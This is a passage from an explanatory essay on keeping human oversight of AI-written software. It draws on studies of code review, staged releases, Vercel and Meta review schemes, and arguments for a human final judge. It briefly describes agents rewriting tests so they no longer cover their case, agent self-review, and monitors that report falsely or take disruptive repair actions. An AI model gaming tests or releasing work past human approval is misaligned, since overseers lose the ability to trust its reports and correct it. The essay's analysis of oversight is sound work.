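For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from others there. About 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier.

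| Reviewer's experience | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

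People who had used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not, probably because those with the longest queues are the most likely to try it. Even so, 78% of developers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Developers could review faster and still struggle to keep up if there are many more reviews to do. These results are self-reported, and the survey's response rate was only 9%.

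Review is one of several stages where software can get held up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI's large gains on coding tasks had only partly carried through to released software, and they attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. Roughly, if human effort becomes 10% more expensive relative to AI, producers use only about 2.5% more AI per unit of human effort, because AI can't easily replace what people do. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

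All this shows that people can't carefully read everything agents write. Whether an agent's approval is good enough for what people don't read depends on how quality changes when people read less.

### What happened to quality when people read less?

If human review catches many serious faults, a company that cuts back on it should end up with more faults to fix. He and colleagues looked for signs of this in the changes that developers merged after the June 2025 order:

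1. For each merged pull request, they checked whether its author opened a bug fix in the same code base within seven days.
2. They compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size.
3. A bug fix followed an AI-labelled pull request 5.3 percentage points more often. The typical rate was 45.5%.
4. That could mean AI-written code has more faults, or just that its authors were busier and opened more pull requests of every kind. To tell these apart, the researchers also counted new features, which a fault in the earlier change shouldn't cause. This was their placebo.
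5. New features also followed AI-labelled pull requests more often, by 4.8 points from a typical rate of 58.0%.

The two increases were so close that chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.78), and the result was similar over 14 days. People who submitted AI-written changes were busier afterwards, but fixes did not make up a disproportionate share of their work.

He and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because they didn't know which files each pull request changed. If a programmer changes the refund deadline on Monday and repairs a spelling mistake in the refund email on Thursday, the method counts the repair as a follow-up fix to the deadline change. It also misses repairs made by the programmer's colleagues, and faults nobody has noticed yet.

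Comparing AI-labelled pull requests with others also can't show the effect of overstretched review, because both groups went through it. The company's reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, are more useful evidence. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly while human review shrank. But automated review expanded from about 19% to 84% of pull requests over the study, so it may have caught problems that people no longer did. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but don't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

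*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found similar results in popular open-source projects, where agents' pull requests needed no more follow-up work per line than people's. But the agents differed a lot. Against the same baseline, the odds of a revert were half as high for the best agent and 1.31 times as high for the worst. People may also have given the agents easier, better-specified tasks.

These results cast doubt on the belief that reading every line prevents disaster. However, they come from ordinary business software and open-source projects, and a revert rate can stay the same even when one rare fault leaks every customer's address.

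### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly, even when there are signs that it is wrong. It could make a human check much weaker than it looks, because the person would repeat the AI's mistakes.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. The AI's comments drew their attention to what the AI had noticed, which is a problem if the AI missed the worst fault.

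Knowing that AI helped write code doesn't necessarily make people trust it more. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three with planted faults. Randomly assigned labels described the author as a junior or a very senior engineer and stated whether the author had used AI. The job title biased the ratings, but the AI label didn't. So telling reviewers that AI wrote a change may not make them more careful, and details unrelated to the code can sway them.

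Testers can also rely too much on agents that write and run tests. Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, lists twelve ways this can happen. Five of them could look like this at the shop:

| What the tester trusts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The expected result | The agent's test requires a refund on day 31, and the tester keeps it |
| The evidence | The report lists 200 passing tests, but none sends two requests at once |
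| Delegated work | One agent asks another to check late parcels, and nobody looks at what it checked |
| The agent's willingness to ask | The tester assumes that the agent would have asked about very large refunds |
| Updated tests | The agent rewrites an old test, which no longer covers the case it was for |

Enoiu offers the list as a starting point for research and has no data on how often each problem occurs. There is already reason to worry that agents won't ask questions when they should, since agents in AM-Bench rarely asked when a constraint was missing.

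Feeling responsible seems to help people judge well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. That is a reason to name the person who answers for a release, provided they have time to check.

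### Losing the ability to judge

People who let AI do the work may gradually become worse at checking it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to supervise it, but they need practice doing that work to supervise it well.

In randomised experiments in 2026, Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average didn't make them significantly faster. These developers were learning something new, so the result may not apply to an expert reviewing familiar code. But reviewers need to be able to read and debug code, and the people learning now are supposed to become reviewers later. Shen, who works at Anthropic,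 told Scientific American that people should use AI to deepen their mental effort rather than to avoid that effort.

There are signs of the same problem in the workplace. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described asking code authors why they had done something a certain way and hearing that "AI just did this and I left it like that". In the survey, 62% agreed that reviews now felt less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. A smaller share, 43%, agreed that reviews had become less useful for keeping up with the code base, and 38% disagreed. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

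This is a problem for Monperrus's proposal that people step in for the riskiest changes, which are often the hardest to understand. If agents handle all the routine changes, the shop's programmer may get little practice with the refund code before having to judge a risky change to it.

### Reading a change or watching what the program does

Most of this evidence concerns people who read a code change and try to work out what the program will do. The owner in the sofa case had an easier task, because she only had to judge whether a refund that had already gone out was right.

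People will probably do better at the second task, because they don't have to run the program in their heads or think of the case in advance. The owner also knows best what they want, even if owners sometimes overlook things or change their minds. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written change to an email product that fixed one problem but would have damaged the way people view their mail almost all the time. The team realised this only after accepting the change. Anyone who had opened an email in the new version might have noticed the damage.

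There is little direct evidence for this contrast. No experiment seems to have given people the same faulty program both as a long change to read and as a running program to try. The closest is the small test of TiCoder, in which programmers judged AI-written code much more accurately when the tool asked them about concrete results. But TiCoder also discarded candidate programs that conflicted with their answers, so looking at results may explain only part of the gain. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, but this does not show how well they judge intent.

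People who watch a program can also judge only what they see. The owner could watch a thousand refunds without seeing one go out twice because of a lost reply. The data store's answers were all correct in the tests, so someone had to read the code to catch its seed trick.

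## How can people keep the final decision without reading every line?

The shop's owner can tell whether a refund was right but can't read the program that paid it. In 2026, a woman in a similar position was running a healthcare platform built by AI agents. She kept the final decision by controlling what went live and judging what she could see, but her worst problems came from hidden parts of the system.

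### A healthcare platform without a programmer

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe software that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and note-taking support. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have built it alone, so she had one AI agent write the code and others review it. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and, where they could, compared her account with six months of project records.

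A typical change went like this:

1. The coding agent reread a rulebook, the open tasks and instructions for recurring jobs, because each session started without any memory of the last.
2. The operator described the feature she wanted, and the agent proposed a way to build it. She approved the proposal or revised it.
3. The agent wrote the code, which had to pass the project's tests.
4. A separate agent, which hadn't seen the conversation behind the change, reviewed it.
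5. The change went to staging, a private version of the platform, where the operator tried it out.
6. If she explicitly approved it, the change went into production, the live version.

For difficult decisions, the operator could put the same question to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without giving any model the others' answers. Agents could propose lessons for later sessions, but she had to approve them. File permissions and the design of the system kept the agents away from live data.

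Staging worked well for anything visible. The operator could open a page, try to book an appointment and judge whether the result was what she wanted. But she couldn't see whether a backup was usable or whether an audit had finished. She relied on other software to check those, and several times its reports were falsely reassuring.

The failures suggest four questions to ask of any check:

| Question | What went wrong on the platform | How it could go wrong at the shop |
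|---|---|---|
| Does it look at the outcome itself? | Monitors confirmed steps in the backup process, but not that a usable backup existed | A monitor confirms that the program requested a payment, but not that the customer got the money |
| Is there evidence that it ran? | An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure | The nightly search for double refunds crashes, and the owner takes the silence as good news |
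| Do missing results stay visible? | A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result | Eight of ten checks pass, two never finish, and the report says 100% |
| What can it do if it is wrong? | A monitor mistook slow, legitimate work for a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted operations | A monitor mistakes a slow bank for a failed payment and pays again |

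The owner can ask all four without reading any code. People can sometimes also make a hidden property visible. For example, the operator could have someone restore last night's backup to a spare machine and then look for yesterday's appointments herself.

She told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." When an agent wrote a test for a particular failure, she had the failure recreated on purpose to see whether the test caught it, which is the idea behind mutation testing.

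Ferris and Bonilla also compared the platform's checks with published lists of security concerns that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The existing checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. That is impressive for someone without training, but a check can cover an item and still work badly, as the backup monitors did. Because the lists are public, the models may also have learned them in training.

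The study covers one operator and one platform, without a comparison. The operator helped create the arrangement it describes, so the account may be too favourable. Her building and reviewing agents also came from the same model family and may have missed the same faults. The study doesn't show that the platform was secure, or that it had fewer faults than it would have had with a programmer in charge. But one case is enough to show that a person can have the power of approval and still approve work based on false information.

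### What developers want to keep for themselves

Professional developers set roughly the same limits on AI as the operator did. *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2025 survey in which 860 Microsoft developers described where they did and didn't want AI in their work. The researchers condensed the answers into 35 guidelines, which 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer rated a year later.

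| Guideline | Relevant to my work | I want to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| AI must not certify the correctness or quality of its own output | 91% | 83% |
| AI must not make or finalise consequential design and planning decisions, such as inferring unstated requirements | 92% | 84% |
| AI must ask for clarification instead of acting on missing or inferred context | 99% | 98% |

The percentages leave out people who answered "unsure". The guideline on design decisions also covers software architecture, business logic and assigning tasks to people, so someone who rejected it may not have minded the part about requirements.

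These ratings show which guidelines developers endorse, but nobody measured whether teams that follow them produce better software. Only 8.3% of the developers invited at Microsoft responded, and the researchers acknowledge that people may endorse a rule they wouldn't keep following in daily work. It is also easy to agree that agents should ask questions, as nearly all the developers did. One developer pointed out that too many questions interrupt work, and wanted agents to ask according to the risk.

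*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently. An organisation can let an agent review its own code and still have a person approve the result, so the 47% may not all be leaving the final decision to AI.

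A rule against self-approval is much stronger if the agent can't break it. One developer in the study by Choudhuri and colleagues wanted tools, rather than instructions to the agent, to enforce human approval. At the shop, an agent without the password to the live system can't release a new refund program, even if it misreads its instructions or convinces itself that an exception is justified.

### Releasing in stages

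Some faults will appear only in real use, however carefully people approve a change. Krentsel and colleagues therefore propose a second loop around the usual one. In the inner loop, an agent revises the program until it passes the evaluator. In the outer loop, people revise the requirements, the assumptions and the evaluator based on what happens in deployment.

The outer loop depends on releasing software gradually, so that a mistake shows up while it can still do little damage. The new refund program could go through four stages:

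| Stage | What the new program does | What it might reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decides last year's requests without paying anyone | It refuses a customer whose parcel took five weeks | Anything that didn't come up last year |
| Shadow deployment | Decides today's requests, while only the old program pays | It would refund $2,400 for a sofa within a second | Faults in sending the money |
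| Canary release | Pays a small group of real customers | The bank rejects some of its payments | Rare faults |
| Wider release | Pays more customers as the evidence improves | It pays twice after a lost reply | Faults that nobody is watching for |

Say a customer returns the sofa during shadow deployment. The owner sees the decision on a list, objects, and writes a fourth rule requiring a person to approve any refund above $1,000. An agent adds the rule to the program and a test to the evaluator before any money has left the account.

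The program then passes the canary stage, and a month into the wider release an alarm reports that a customer has received $40 twice. The outer loop goes like this:

1. **Keep the evidence.** The team stops the rollout and saves the request, the payment records and the exact version of the program.
2. **Find out what has to change.** The tests never included a lost reply, so this is a model gap.
3. **Revise it.** The team changes the stand-in for the payment service so that it sometimes loses a reply.
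4. **Rerun the inner loop.** The program now fails its tests. An agent rewrites it to ask the payment service whether a payment went through before trying again.
5. **Release again in stages**, with a limit on how many customers the new version can affect.

If the team had only repaired the program, the next version could have brought the fault back without failing a test.

A canary release that shows no errors is weak evidence against rare faults. Suppose the payment service loses one reply in 1,000. Fifty refunds have only about a 5% chance of including a lost reply (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), and it takes about 3,000 refunds to raise that to 95%. Dropping a reply on purpose in a test would expose the fault at once. Krentsel and colleagues recommend causing failures like this before the canary stage, though this helps only with failures that somebody has thought of.

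Stopping a release also takes some preparation. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop. If only the owner may stop refunds and the alarm goes off at 3 a.m., the program could keep paying twice until the owner wakes up. It would be safer if the alarm paused payments automatically and only a person could restart them. A false alarm would then delay some refunds, which is much less harmful than the automatic repairs on the healthcare platform.

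The same paper warns that restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one did to the outside world. The shop can switch back to its old program in minutes, but the customer still has the extra $40, and someone has to ask for it back or write it off. When nobody with authority is available, Krentsel and colleagues would limit agents to reversible actions. The refund program could hold the sofa request overnight, for example, but couldn't pay it.

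The individual techniques are decades old, and many companies use them. The complete loop is a proposal, and Krentsel and colleagues don't compare teams that follow it with teams that don't.

### Which changes deserve a person's attention?

Reviewers already have more code than they can read, so they have to choose what to review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 36% of developers said they assess a change's risk to decide how closely to read it, and 40% said they prioritise their review queues. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, suggests considering what happens if the change breaks, how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it. By these criteria, a throwaway prototype needs little review and the refund program needs a lot.

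Vercel, a company that hosts websites, has published its actual scheme. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* covers a code base with more than 400 pull requests a week, all of which used to need a person's approval. Over half of those approvals came without a single comment. Now an AI model reads each pull request and labels its risk:

- **High risk** includes changes to payments, logins, security, infrastructure and the integrity of data. A person must approve these.
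- **Low risk** includes styling, documentation, tests and features that are switched off. An agent can approve these, though the author can still ask for a human review.

Some fixed rules override the AI's risk label. A pull request that changes 100 or more files always counts as high risk, changes to certain protected files always need a human reviewer, and the agent can't approve work by first-time contributors.

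Vercel introduced AI approval of pull requests in three phases. At first, the AI only labelled pull requests, and the team spent about three weeks improving its accuracy. Then engineers could see its reasons and dispute them. The agent could approve changes only in the third phase. The company had decided in advance to end the experiment if developers reverted more than 5.1% of changes (three times the usual rate), if rollbacks of the live site tripled, or if the team turned against it.

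Developers merged 671 low-risk pull requests without human review and reverted none. They reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk ones that people reviewed. These numbers are too small to show which group was safer, and engineers chose which changes to have reviewed. Reverts also count only faults that somebody noticed. Still, these results are good evidence that skipping review of such changes didn't cause frequent, obvious trouble.

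The scheme was less successful at making people careful with risky changes. During the experiment, a change to how the site redirects visitors caused an incident after a person approved it, even though the AI had correctly labelled it high risk. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and they raised security concerns in 27.2% of high-risk reviews, up from 6.3%. But the share of high-risk changes they rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. Google's Gemini assigned the labels, but Vercel's own AI agent approved changes, so Vercel has an interest in the result.

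Meta's system, RADAR, works on a much larger scale. According to Adams and colleagues, a change written by a person has to get through several checks to skip the usual review:

1. Its author must have a suitable role and belong to a team that responds to incidents. The change must not touch open-source code or code subject to US financial-reporting rules.
2. A statistical model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% pass.
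3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, and must find only safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code.
4. If the change passes, its author can release it and have a person review it afterwards. Stricter checks can remove the need for that later review too.

Changes written by automated tools follow different rules. A set of instructions for Meta's code-editing agent qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days. Changes that pass wait a while before being merged, so a person can still reject them.

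RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted over 331,000. Meta's developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and incidents were a fiftieth as frequent. However, RADAR was designed to pick the safest changes, which Adams and colleagues acknowledge limits what the comparison can show.

The risk model they describe can still miss harmful changes. For example, it might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one ((60/10) ÷ (40/90)), but 40% of the harmful changes would go unflagged.

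A model that learns from past incidents is also unlikely to help with a requirement nobody has stated. The change that lets the refund program pay within a second could be tiny, well tested and similar to hundreds of harmless ones. A rule that a person must approve any change to code that moves money would send it to a reviewer, but the reviewer would still have to think of the case of expensive refunds.

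*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a scheme that reduces human review by letting people review their own eligible changes with AI help, instead of waiting for a colleague. The Claude Code team at Anthropic aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents, according to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). That target is sensible for faults that people notice quickly, but not for hidden ones such as data leaks.

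### Does human code review have a future?

In *What are code reviews even for?* (2026), Brian Houck, a researcher at the software company DX who co-wrote the developer guidelines, worries about what teams will lose if they automate review. He argues that review also spreads knowledge, teaches junior engineers and gives a team shared ownership of its code. He blames much of today's review overload on old bad habits, such as submitting code without a detailed description. In a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% said they always wrote one. Houck wants AI to do the routine checks so that people can spend their time on changes that need judgment.

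Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, wants the same benefits but thinks review is a bad way to get them. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, asks why a team should finish something before discussing whether it was the right thing to build. She would have people compare designs before anyone writes code, learn from each other by programming in pairs, and turn important design constraints into automatic checks. People would still review exceptional changes, such as a new architecture, a sensitive security boundary or anything the team isn't confident about. "We need engineers to understand systems, not diffs", she writes. (A diff is the list of lines that a change adds and removes.)

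Kirill Skrygan, chief executive of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, expects manual review to be almost gone within two years. *The end of manual code review?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he thinks agents built on different models will check each other's work, while people write the rules that the software must always obey. JetBrains has already tried this in some teams. Once, when two employees gave an agent contradictory instructions, it replied that they would have to settle their differences before it could continue.

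Human review seems unlikely to disappear everywhere within two years. In a survey of 500 engineering leaders that Stokel-Walker cites, 57% still required a person to review every line of AI-written code. Official policy may lag behind practice, though, since human review has already shrunk at some companies without any measured collapse in quality.

Houck and Laycock agree more than their titles suggest. Both want people to concentrate on the changes that matter and engineers to understand the software they are responsible for. They disagree about whether reading finished changes is a good way to gain that understanding. Neither directly compares teams that review with teams that pair and design together, so the question remains a matter of experience and taste.

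None of the three positions is enough for the shop's owner. Skrygan's agents would enforce the three refund rules and still send out the $2,400. A design session of the kind Laycock recommends might bring up expensive refunds, but people sometimes realize what they want only when they see a result. Houck's reviewer would probably be checking the code for mistakes, not thinking about sofa refunds. Somebody who knows the shop still has to look at what the program does, whatever happens to code review.

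### Dividing up the work

The table below shows one way the shop could divide the work on its refund program. Nobody has tested this division as a whole, but each row draws on the evidence about that task. The division assumes that agents can't change the approved rules or release anything without permission.

| Task | What AI may do | What a person decides | Evidence for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
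| Running tests | Run them after every change and repair the program when one fails | Whether anyone may weaken or remove a test | Raw results, including a list of tests that didn't run |
| Triage of fault reports | Reproduce faults, group duplicates and suggest how serious they are | Which faults to fix first | A failure that anyone can rerun, and knowledge of how customers use the program |
| Writing expected results | Work them out from the approved rules and find cases that the rules leave open | The right result in each open case | Concrete examples, such as a lamp that took five weeks to arrive |
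| Reviewing code | Approve routine changes and point out suspicious parts of the rest | Which kinds of change are routine, and whether to accept any change that affects payments or customer data | Reverts, incidents and a close look at a sample of the changes that AI approved |
| Approving requirements | Draft rules, find conflicts and list its own assumptions | Whether a draft becomes the shop's policy | What the rule would have done with last year's orders |
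| Proving properties | Write the proof and look for useless programs that meet the specification | Whether the specification and its assumptions are right | Examples of what the specification allows, in plain language |
| Judging usability | Try common tasks and report where it got stuck | Whether the program is good enough for customers | Customers asking for a refund in staging, without help |
| Monitoring | Watch payments, raise alarms and pause refunds | What triggers a pause, and when refunds restart | A deliberate double payment in a test, which the alarm must catch |
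| Release | Prepare the new version, run each stage and stop at the agreed limits | Whether to release it, and when to include more customers | Results from each stage, and a list of what nobody has checked |

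## Would a human judge still be needed if AI judged better than people?

Suppose that in a few years an AI system can predict whether the owner would accept any version of the refund program, and does so more reliably than the shop's programmer or manager. Many of the reasons for keeping a person in charge would disappear. The AI would rarely approve faulty code, and it would notice that a $2,400 refund needs a second look. It would also have to report its verdicts honestly, or its good judgment would be no use to the shop. How well an AI does these things depends on the particular model, and could improve with better ones.

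Three arguments for a human final judge seem to hold even if AI judges better than people. First, the owner is entitled to decide, however well an AI predicts the decision. Second, an AI's agreement with the owner's past verdicts can't show that it will agree about a new kind of case. Third, somebody has to answer for any harm.

### Who decides what counts as good enough?

Krentsel and colleagues write that agents "lack the authority to define stakeholder intent". They mostly assert this, but one could argue for it in five steps:

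1. Software is good enough when the people entitled to judge it find it acceptable.
2. On some questions, nothing settles what is acceptable until one of those people decides.
3. The right to decide comes from a person's position, such as owning the shop. Being good at predicting decisions doesn't confer it.
4. So an AI that predicts the owner's decisions perfectly still has no right to make them.
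5. On those questions, a person with the right has to decide, or has to authorise someone or something else to decide.

Even if AI judged better than people, a shop's owner would still need to set the limit above which a person must approve a refund. Both $1,000 and $1,500 would be sensible, and neither is the shop's rule until the owner picks it. An AI might be certain that the owner will choose $1,000, but its prediction wouldn't make that the rule.

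One objection is that owners make mistakes. If the owner approves a program and regrets it a month later, the approval can't have made the program good. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a scorer's ruling in an ordinary game is final but can still be wrong, because there is a scoring rule. He contrasted this with an imagined game whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer can't be wrong.

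The refund program involves both kinds of decision. If the owner approves it believing that it refuses late requests, and it doesn't, the owner is wrong about a fact and the AI should point this out. But suppose the owner wants to approve every refund above $1,000 personally. The AI can explain that this takes more time than it is worth, and the owner can still want to do it.

A different objection is that the owner could tell the AI, "Release any version you think I would accept." The fifth step allows this. Krentsel and colleagues also accept that people can delegate routine decisions within set limits, and that human authority doesn't require a person to review every step. So the argument supports the owner's power to set and later change the terms, but not a requirement that the owner look at every release.

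The argument also applies much better to some software than to others. For example, a payroll program might calculate a week's pay for an employee who worked 45 hours at $20 an hour. US federal law entitles most hourly workers to time and a half beyond 40 hours a week, so the right pay is 40 × $20 + 5 × $30 = $950. If the program pays $900, that is wrong even if the employer approves it. The law sets the standard, so an AI that knows the law better than the payroll clerk is the better judge. The employer still decides what the law leaves open, such as whether to pay double time instead.

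The quality of a computer game depends almost entirely on how players react to it. If half of them give up on the last level in frustration, no formula or expert can show that they were wrong to be frustrated. An AI trained on millions of play sessions might predict their reaction better than the game's designer could, but the players themselves judge the game after its release, by playing on or giving up. So a person doesn't necessarily have to approve the game beforehand, even though people's reactions are the standard. The designer does have to decide who the game is for, because a level that frustrates most players may delight the few who love hard games.

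The refund program raises both kinds of question. The amount a customer paid is a matter of record, and the owner sets the approval limit. Some questions belong to neither group, because other people have rights too. In the EU, for example, customers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, and the owner's approval doesn't make it acceptable for a program to refuse those cancellations.

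### Could an AI stand in for the owner?

An owner who is tired of judging refunds might train an AI on past verdicts and let it judge them instead. Krentsel and colleagues warn that the AI could match every verdict it was trained on and still disagree with the owner about new cases.

Suppose the shop trains two stand-ins on the same record of which refunds the owner let the program pay immediately and which the owner wanted to see first. Stand-in A learns to ask about any refund above $1,000, while stand-in B learns to ask about a refund for anything a van delivered.

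| Refund | Delivered by | Owner | Stand-in A | Stand-in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, $40 | Post | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Coat, $180 | Post | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Wardrobe, $1,300 | Van | Ask me | Ask | Ask |
| Sofa, $2,400 | Van | Ask me | Ask | Ask |
| Camera, $1,800 (new) | Post | Unknown | Ask | Pay |
| Garden bench, $90 (new) | Van | Unknown | Pay | Ask |

Both stand-ins score 100% on the record because every expensive item in it was also bulky. Adding another 10,000 lamps and sofas to the record wouldn't help tell them apart.

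In general terms, the argument is:

1. Any record of verdicts is finite.
2. More than one rule fits it.
3. Rules that fit the record equally well can disagree about a case outside it.
4. The record alone can't show which rule the owner would agree with in that case.
5. So a perfect match with past verdicts doesn't certify a stand-in for new cases.

This is true of anything that learns from examples, including people, and it doesn't show that stand-ins will often be wrong. A capable AI also knows a lot about shops, so it would probably guess that the owner cares more about money than about vans. It could still be wrong, because collecting a bulky item costs the shop money too.

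One remedy is to ask the owner about cases where the stand-ins disagree, as the AI did with the lamp that arrived late. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should ask a person about its first four-figure refund. That works if the case is recognizably new. The camera case is harder to spot because the shop has already handled refunds of that size and plenty of items sent by post, but not the two together.

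Comparing stand-ins also fails when they make the same mistake. Suppose a widow asks for a $300 refund on a coat to go to her own card because her late husband's account is closed. Both stand-ins would pay at once, but the owner might want to see paperwork first.

Writing down how the owner judges, instead of training on examples, doesn't avoid the problem. The written rules would have to cover how the owner handles unfamiliar cases and changes their mind, which Krentsel and colleagues compare to building a "human simulator". They point out that when early AI researchers tried to turn experts' judgment into rules, the rules became inconsistent and expensive to maintain.

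Using a stand-in can also gradually eliminate the evidence needed to check it. Once it handles all the refunds, the owner gives no new verdicts that could reveal a mistake or a change of mind. If the owner still checks some cases but sees the AI's recommendation first, it may partly influence their verdicts. Krentsel and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of asking for the person's judgment before revealing the agent's.

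### Are human stand-ins any better?

A company with a million users can't ask all of them about every decision, so a product manager usually decides on their behalf. Krentsel and colleagues count such delegates as stakeholders, along with domain experts and compliance reviewers, and expect them to consult users and draw on policies, standards and experience. But like an AI, a product manager has seen only a limited number of users' reactions and can be wrong about the next one, so this should disqualify the manager too if it disqualifies an AI.

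The first of three possible replies is that people may be better than AI at guessing how others will react to something new, because people live similar lives. That is plausible today, but it depends on AI being worse at guessing, so it wouldn't justify keeping a human judge if AI judged better.

The company also appointed the manager and can dismiss them. This concerns the manager's authority rather than their accuracy, and the company could appoint and dismiss an AI too.

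The strongest objection to letting AI judge is about scale. A product manager's blind spot affects one company's products, but one AI model deciding for the owners of 10,000 shops could make the same mistake about cameras in all of them. That is a good reason to limit how many decisions one model makes, but not a reason to have a human make them.

So the objection is largely right. A shop shouldn't reject an AI merely because it stands in for the owner, and it could test whether the AI or the manager does that better. Suppose the owner judges 200 new refunds without seeing anyone's prediction, and the AI matches 196 of the verdicts while the manager matches 181. The shop should then trust the AI more than the manager with refunds like those. But a test of 200 refunds, like a small canary release, will probably miss rare kinds of case. The owner should therefore keep judging a few cases personally,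 especially strange ones, whoever handles the rest.

### Does the person who answers for harm have to be the judge?

The accountability argument starts from the people whom software harms:

1. Software can harm people, and they are owed compensation and an explanation.
2. An AI system can't compensate anyone, because it owns nothing and courts don't treat it as someone who can owe a debt.
3. So a person or an organisation has to answer for the harm.
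4. Nobody can fairly answer for a decision they didn't make.
5. So a person has to make the acceptance decision.

The fourth step is the weak one. To be compensated, an injured person needs somebody with money and a legal duty to pay. A drinks company pays when one of its bottles explodes, even if no employee ever looked at that bottle, and employers often pay for their employees' mistakes.

Liability can even be a reason not to use a human judge. If the programmer lets through five harmful releases in 1,000 and the AI lets through one, a company that has to pay for the harm has good reason to choose the AI.

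If the refund program gives a customer's home address to a stranger, somebody has to find out why, explain it to the customer and stop it from happening again, even if the company pays compensation. That person needs to understand how the company chose and supervised its checks, but doesn't need to have approved the change that caused the leak.

Monperrus, who wants AI to replace most code review, considers the objection that accountability rules rely on a named human decision-maker, so it may be unclear who is accountable when an automatically approved change causes harm. He replies that ethical scrutiny belongs in setting requirements and monitoring after release, not in reviewing individual changes. He is probably right about many cases. For example, a plan makes it easier to judge whether the shop should collect customers' birthdays than a list of changed lines does. But a person would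 still need to be accountable for the requirements and the monitoring.

### A signature without understanding

Companies often respond to the accountability argument by having someone sign off on the work. Suppose the shop requires its programmer to sign every change, and agents produce 40 changes a day. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take ten hours, so the programmer signs some without reading them. If one of the changes leaks customers' addresses, the programmer's name is on it, even though they may never have read it.

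The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This arrangement is unfair to the programmer and can make the software less safe. Without the signature, everyone would know that nobody had read the change, but an owner who sees it and believes that somebody did may skip another check.

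The fourth step of the accountability argument is somewhat persuasive here. It can be fair to hold a company liable for a decision that none of its employees made, but it is fair to blame an individual only if they had the time, information and power to decide otherwise.

A signature is more useful if it covers something the signer can know. Each month, for example, the programmer could sign a statement that they had planted 50 faults in test changes and the AI reviewer had caught 46, that no new version had reached more than 5% of customers on its first day, and that they had tried the emergency stop and it worked. The programmer would then be responsible for how the shop judges software, without claiming to have judged every change.

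### What do laws and standards require?

As of December 2026, the main rules for medical devices, aircraft and digital products in the EU put most duties on companies and rarely require a named person to approve software.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What an individual has to do |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on software used to make medical devices | The manufacturer | Test the software under their own name, and sign an approval only where necessary (recommended) |
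| IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software | The manufacturer | Nothing specific, because the company decides who does each task |
| ISO 13485, a standard for medical device quality | The manufacturer | Authorise the release of products, under a recorded name |
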